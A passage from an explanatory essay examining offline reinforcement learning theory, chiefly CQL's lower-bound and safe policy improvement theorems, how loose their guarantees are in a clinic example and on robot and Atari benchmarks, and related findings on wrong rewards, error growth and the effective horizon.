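CQL's lower-bound theorem guarantees that the policy's estimated value is at most its true value if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. Under the Hoeffding limits used earlier, sampling error in the clinic's 1,000 rows could raise the estimated return of always treating by as much as 9.2. The penalty lowers that estimate by 18.8α, so α has to be at least about 0.49. But with that α, the policy CQL selects treats only 18% of flares and has a return of 6.49, compared with 6.24 for current practice.

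The improvement theorem is a safe policy improvement guarantee, with the behaviour policy as the baseline and a tolerance of

ζ = 2 × ( C_r/(1-γ) + γR_max C_T/(1-γ)² ) × average of √( |A| (D(s) + 1) / n(s) ) - estimated gain

Here R_max is the largest possible size of a reward, |A| is the number of actions, and n(s) is the number of rows from state s. C_r and C_T bound the errors in the estimated rewards and transitions. The average is over the states the new policy visits in the estimated model.

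The clinic's rewards are known, and for the policy of always treating, Hoeffding's inequality gives a C_T of about 3.1. This makes ζ about 50, on a scale of 0 to 10. The clinic would need about a million rows to rule out a loss this way, whereas 1,000 rows were enough when the two policies were compared within each plausible model.

The formula has no finite value on the robot tasks. Their actions are continuous, so |A| is infinite. D is also infinite for any policy that can take an action different from the recorded one in a state that occurs only once, because the estimated behaviour policy gives the recorded action a probability of 1 there. Hardly any state occurs twice in the data.

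Suppose a video game has six actions, γ is 0.99, rewards lie between -1 and 1, and every screen appears once in the log. With known rewards and C_T = 1, ζ is about 48,500 even for a policy that copies the log exactly, although no two returns can differ by more than 200. Reducing ζ to 200 would take about 59,000 rows for every screen. A realistic C_T would be larger than 1, since it grows with the number of states.

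Kumar and colleagues leave the constants as symbols. In their experiments, they compare returns and test the lower bound, but they do not report a value of ζ.

### The program that Kumar and colleagues ran

The lower-bound theorems cover finite state spaces, linear function classes and a type of very wide network whose training is almost linear. Kumar and colleagues leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. In their 2026 paper on estimating Q*, Liu and colleagues present what they say is the first analysis of how much data CQL needs beyond finite state spaces. Their framework combines completeness with a further condition, such as the value gap described earlier, but training a large network doesn't ensure that either holds.

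The penalty weight α also differs. The theorem requires α to exceed a threshold that depends on row counts and unknown constants, but on the robot tasks the program adjusts α during training. It raises α when the gap between the two averages in the penalty exceeds a budget τ, and otherwise lowers it towards zero.

This rule can make the predicted values far too low or too high. With τ = 2, α sometimes reached the millions and the predicted values fell to about minus a million, which is a valid lower bound but too loose to be useful. With τ = 10 on data from human demonstrations, some predicted values diverged above a million, so they were not lower bounds. Kumar and colleagues therefore used 5 for the demonstration tasks and 10 for the walking robots.

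The theorems describe the values that CQL reaches after repeating its update indefinitely, but on the robot tasks the program stops after a million gradient steps (small adjustments to the network's parameters). Kumar and colleagues call deciding when to stop an open problem, because offline Q-learning lacks a proper validation error, and they list early stopping as future work.

With these settings, CQL's penalty produced the lower bound that the theorem leads one to expect, at least on the one robot checked. On three datasets for that robot, the one-legged Hopper, CQL's predicted value was below the measured discounted return by 43, 11 and 7. The lowest prediction from an ensemble of twenty networks was too high by about 2,500 to 885,000.

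### Choosing settings with a simulator

Kumar and colleagues stress that they chose τ by looking at predicted values, without running any policies. A hospital could do the same. But they also compared the automatically adjusted α with a fixed value of 5 in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot navigates a maze. In one medium maze, the robot reached the goal 53% of the time with the automatic version and 21% with the fixed one. In one large maze, the rates were 15% and 2%. Results also depended on the policy's learning rate, and one setting that seemed better on some robot tasks did badly on human demonstrations.

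Like the tuning of MOPO's λ, these comparisons need a simulator. A developer with only the logged data might have chosen the fixed α and got a policy that almost never reaches the goal in the large maze. Benchmark scores obtained this way are therefore a poor guide to how the same algorithm would perform in a hospital, and none of the theorems accounts for the use of a simulator.

### The same theorem in later algorithms

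Later work used CQL's improvement theorem as a template. In *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) penalise the values of unfamiliar states instead of unfamiliar actions, and prove a similar improvement theorem. Its ζ has the same leading factor as CQL's but also contains a constant, c, for which the theorem gives no value.

The lower-bound theorem applies only if every penalised state could also occur in the data. The implementation, however, is designed to sample states around the dataset. It uses an ensemble of networks to predict where the policy's actions would lead, and lowers the values of those states. This is a sensible way to keep a policy close to the data, but the ratio in the theorem has a zero denominator for states outside the data's distribution. The implementation also adjusts its penalty weight with a budget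 τ, as CQL does.

DOMAIN, the model-based method of Liu and colleagues, follows the same pattern. Its abstract lists a guarantee of safe policy improvement beside an average gain of 1.8% on the D4RL benchmark. The gain was measured, but a reader could easily think the theorem explains it. For the theorem to support a gain of that size, ζ would have to be negative, or at least small compared with the return.

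Researchers have computed ζ for small finite problems. For SPIBB with a threshold of ten, ζ was more than two hundred times the largest possible loss. For CQL with continuous actions, nobody could compute a finite ζ from the published formula.

### Comparisons with imitation

Behaviour cloning trains a network to predict the logged action in each state. It ignores rewards, so a method that uses them should do better. The table gives some of the scores that Kumar and colleagues report, on a scale where 100 is expert performance.

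| Task and data | Behaviour cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, expert | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Hopper, expert | 109.0 | 109.9 |
| HalfCheetah, random and expert | 1.3 | 92.5 |
| Hopper, random and expert | 10.1 | 110.5 |
| Robotic hand with a pen, human demonstrations | 34.4 | 37.5 |
| Robotic hand with a pen, "cloned" data | 56.9 | 39.2 |

Across all 18 datasets for walking and running robots, CQL scored higher on 16. Its advantage was largest when the log mixed good and bad behaviour. This agrees with the theory of pessimism, in which copying is enough if an expert produced the log, but can fail when the best actions are a minority. (The scores of the other methods need some caution. All five have identical scores on two different datasets for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, so at least one row is probably a copying error.)

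Kumar and colleagues write that only CQL improves on imitation for the robotic hand. This is true of most of the hand tasks, but imitation was well ahead on the cloned pen data. Every method scored below 10 on several other tasks.

CQL's advantage also depends on how much good behaviour the log contains. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the proportion of random data on two robot tasks and found that CQL's performance fell as the proportion rose. The penalty could explain this. For a policy that always takes the expert's action in some state, D is 1/p - 1, where p is that action's share of the state's rows. D is 1 when half of the rows are expert and 9 when a tenth are, so the same α discourages expert behaviour nine times as strongly when only a tenth are.

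### Good policies from wrong rewards

A theorem about return implies nothing about a policy's true return if the rewards in the data are wrong. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports an experiment that replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by -1. The researchers trained about 16,000 policies using five algorithms, including CQL, on data that included 15 D4RL datasets and 15 robot-arm tasks. For each D4RL setting, they used ten random seeds and ran every final policy for 50 episodes.

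On several Hopper and Walker2d datasets, ATAC and PSPI, two algorithms proven to be pessimistic, generally learned good policies from all three kinds of wrong reward. These policies often outperformed both imitation and the policy that had collected the data, and in a few cases they outperformed the policies learned from the true rewards.

Both the data and the algorithm help explain this result. In these tasks an episode ends when the robot falls, so long episodes tend to be good ones. A pessimistic algorithm assigns low values to anything outside the data, and the learned policy can avoid that penalty indefinitely only by keeping the robot upright.

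For example, suppose the wrong reward is -0.5 at every step, the lowest possible reward is -1, and γ = 0.99. A robot that never falls has a return of -50. If it falls after 100 steps into a state missing from the log, a pessimistic algorithm assigns a reward of -1 to every later step, which gives a return of about -68. Staying upright therefore has the higher estimated return, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether the robot falls.

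When training on wrong rewards, the researchers removed the rows that marked the end of an episode for these two robots. If the log had recorded a fall as the end of an episode, with a value of zero, falling would have had a return of about -32 and looked better than staying upright.

A version of this explanation has been proved. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves the problem of maximising the reward in the data without leaving the states and actions that the data cover. If every policy that stays within the data is nearly optimal, even a wrong reward leads to a nearly optimal policy. The proof covers several pessimistic algorithms, but it does not account for the difficulty of finding the best policy.

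The effect disappeared when the data did not favour survival. In HalfCheetah, where every episode lasts 1,000 steps, the wrong rewards mostly produced policies no better than imitation. On datasets collected by many different policies, the true rewards generally gave better results, because a policy could stay within the data in many ways and only some of them were good. More varied data improve coverage, which strengthens the theorems' guarantees, but they also make the algorithm depend more on a correct reward.

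The results for CQL were weaker, and the paper reports them inconsistently. It says that CQL with wrong rewards almost completely failed on all the Walker2d datasets, but also that every algorithm reached expert level on the Walker2d expert dataset.

These results make ordinary benchmark scores harder to interpret. A policy trained on the true rewards may do well mainly because the log contains few ways to keep doing badly. The paper proposes measuring this effect by dividing the optimal return by the gap between that return and the return of the worst of the three wrong-reward policies. If the optimum is 100 and that policy scores 80, the result is 5. If it scores 0, the result is 1, which means the log provides no such help.

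On the robot-arm tasks, imitation often had a higher success rate than offline algorithms trained on the true rewards. Each dataset had 10 trajectories from a hand-written controller and 100 from the same controller with random noise added.

The same tendency could do harm in a hospital. Suppose patients' records end at discharge, and the analyst forgets to mark discharge as a good outcome. The patients who took longest to recover then have the longest records, and an algorithm that tries to stay within the data might learn to prolong treatment. The researchers warn that even the right reward may not lead to the right behaviour if the bias in the data runs against the user's intention.

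### Errors that grow despite good features

Networks trained on large datasets often learn features that transfer well to other prediction tasks. *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021) tested whether such features also make offline learning reliable. It used features from networks already trained on the same task, which is an unusually favourable starting point. Errors still grew substantially across a range of tasks, and offline learning was stable only when the data came from a distribution very close to that of the new policy.

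The lower bound for linear features shows that errors can grow geometrically, and the experiments suggest that this isn't limited to specially constructed problems. Even a modest growth factor can ruin an estimate over a long horizon. An error that grows by 10% per step is about 117 times as large after 50 steps.

The survival-instinct results are consistent with errors growing under distribution shift, because a pessimistic algorithm avoids that shift by staying close to the data. Staying close also limits how much the algorithm can improve on the policy that collected the data. A hospital interested in a very different treatment policy would have to leave the region near its data where errors stay stable.

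### Longer tasks and larger logs

All the bounds get worse as the horizon grows, and AntMaze scores also fall in larger mazes, which take longer to cross. CQL scored 74 in one version of the smallest maze, 61 in a medium one and 16 in a large one. Imitation scored 65 in the smallest and zero in the other two. Larger mazes differ in other ways too, so these scores are only rough evidence that error grows with any particular power of the horizon.

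Larger logs should help, since the first term of ζ shrinks by a factor of about three when the data grow tenfold. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL for five Atari games on 1% and on 10% of the experience of a program that had learned by playing.

| Game | Score with 1% of the data | Score with 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| Breakout | 61.1 | 269.3 |
| Q*bert | 14,012 | 13,856 |
| Seaquest | 779 | 3,674 |
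| Asterix | 592 | 156 |

Scores with the larger logs were much better in two games, about the same in two, and much worse in Asterix. These differences can't be attributed to log size alone, because α was 4 for the smaller logs and 1 for the larger ones. But they show that a rate of 1/√n is of little use for predicting scores when the user also changes the settings.

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested offline algorithms on datasets up to 1,000 times the usual size. Many existing algorithms stopped improving well below the best possible performance. The paper attributed this mainly to the length of the horizon, and methods that shorten the horizon made better use of the extra data. These results support the theorems' emphasis on the horizon, but not the expectation that more data alone will eventually solve a long task.

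### Guiding design and certifying a policy

Theorists can reply that these theorems were never meant to give a numerical guarantee that a hospital could use. Che argues that sufficient conditions show where an algorithm is likely to fail, so that developers look for new techniques instead of tuning endlessly. Jiang and Xie describe fitted-Q evaluation as a prototype of many popular methods, which suggests that analysing it can help explain the more complicated ones.

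CQL provides some evidence for this defence. An earlier form of its penalty only lowered values. In theory, also raising the values of logged actions gives a tighter lower bound on the policy's value, and in experiments this change increased the return on one Hopper dataset from 1,028 to 1,866. On another dataset it made almost no difference. Another theorem requires the policy to change slowly, so Kumar and colleagues set its learning rate to a tenth of the usual one. In the survival-instinct experiments, the two algorithms with proven pessimism kept the robots upright for longer, while policies from CQL and a popular method without explicit pessimism often lasted about as long as the policies that had collected the data.

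However, the evidence in each case is experimental. The developers took an idea from the theorem, then had to measure whether it worked with a neural network. A different theorem, or a good guess, could have led to the same design.

A bound can also be far too large and still be useful for comparing problems. If it is always a thousand times too high, it still ranks tasks correctly by difficulty. One can test whether a bound ranks tasks correctly by computing it on benchmark tasks and comparing the values with the results of deep algorithms.

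In *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023), Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan compared theoretical bounds with the performance of deep algorithms in online learning, where the program can experiment. They built complete tables of the states and transitions of 155 deterministic benchmark environments to compute the bounds exactly. Earlier bounds correlated poorly with whether two standard deep algorithms succeeded.

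A new measure, the "effective horizon", did better. Here the term means roughly the number of steps one has to look ahead to find the best action if random play is used to estimate what happens afterwards, rather than 1/(1-γ). The clinic is an easy case by this measure. Treating a flare has a higher value than waiting even if all later decisions are random, so looking one step ahead is enough.

This result doesn't carry over directly to offline learning, where the data may not include the best action. An offline version would also need to account for each dataset's coverage. Still, the online result shows that a theory can be judged by its predictions even when its bounds are loose, and that the usual bounds did not pass this test online.

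The defence therefore justifies proving such theorems and using them to choose what to build, but not calling a trained policy safe just because its algorithm has an improvement theorem. With ζ = 50, the theorem for the clinic would also hold for a policy that left every patient in a flare forever.
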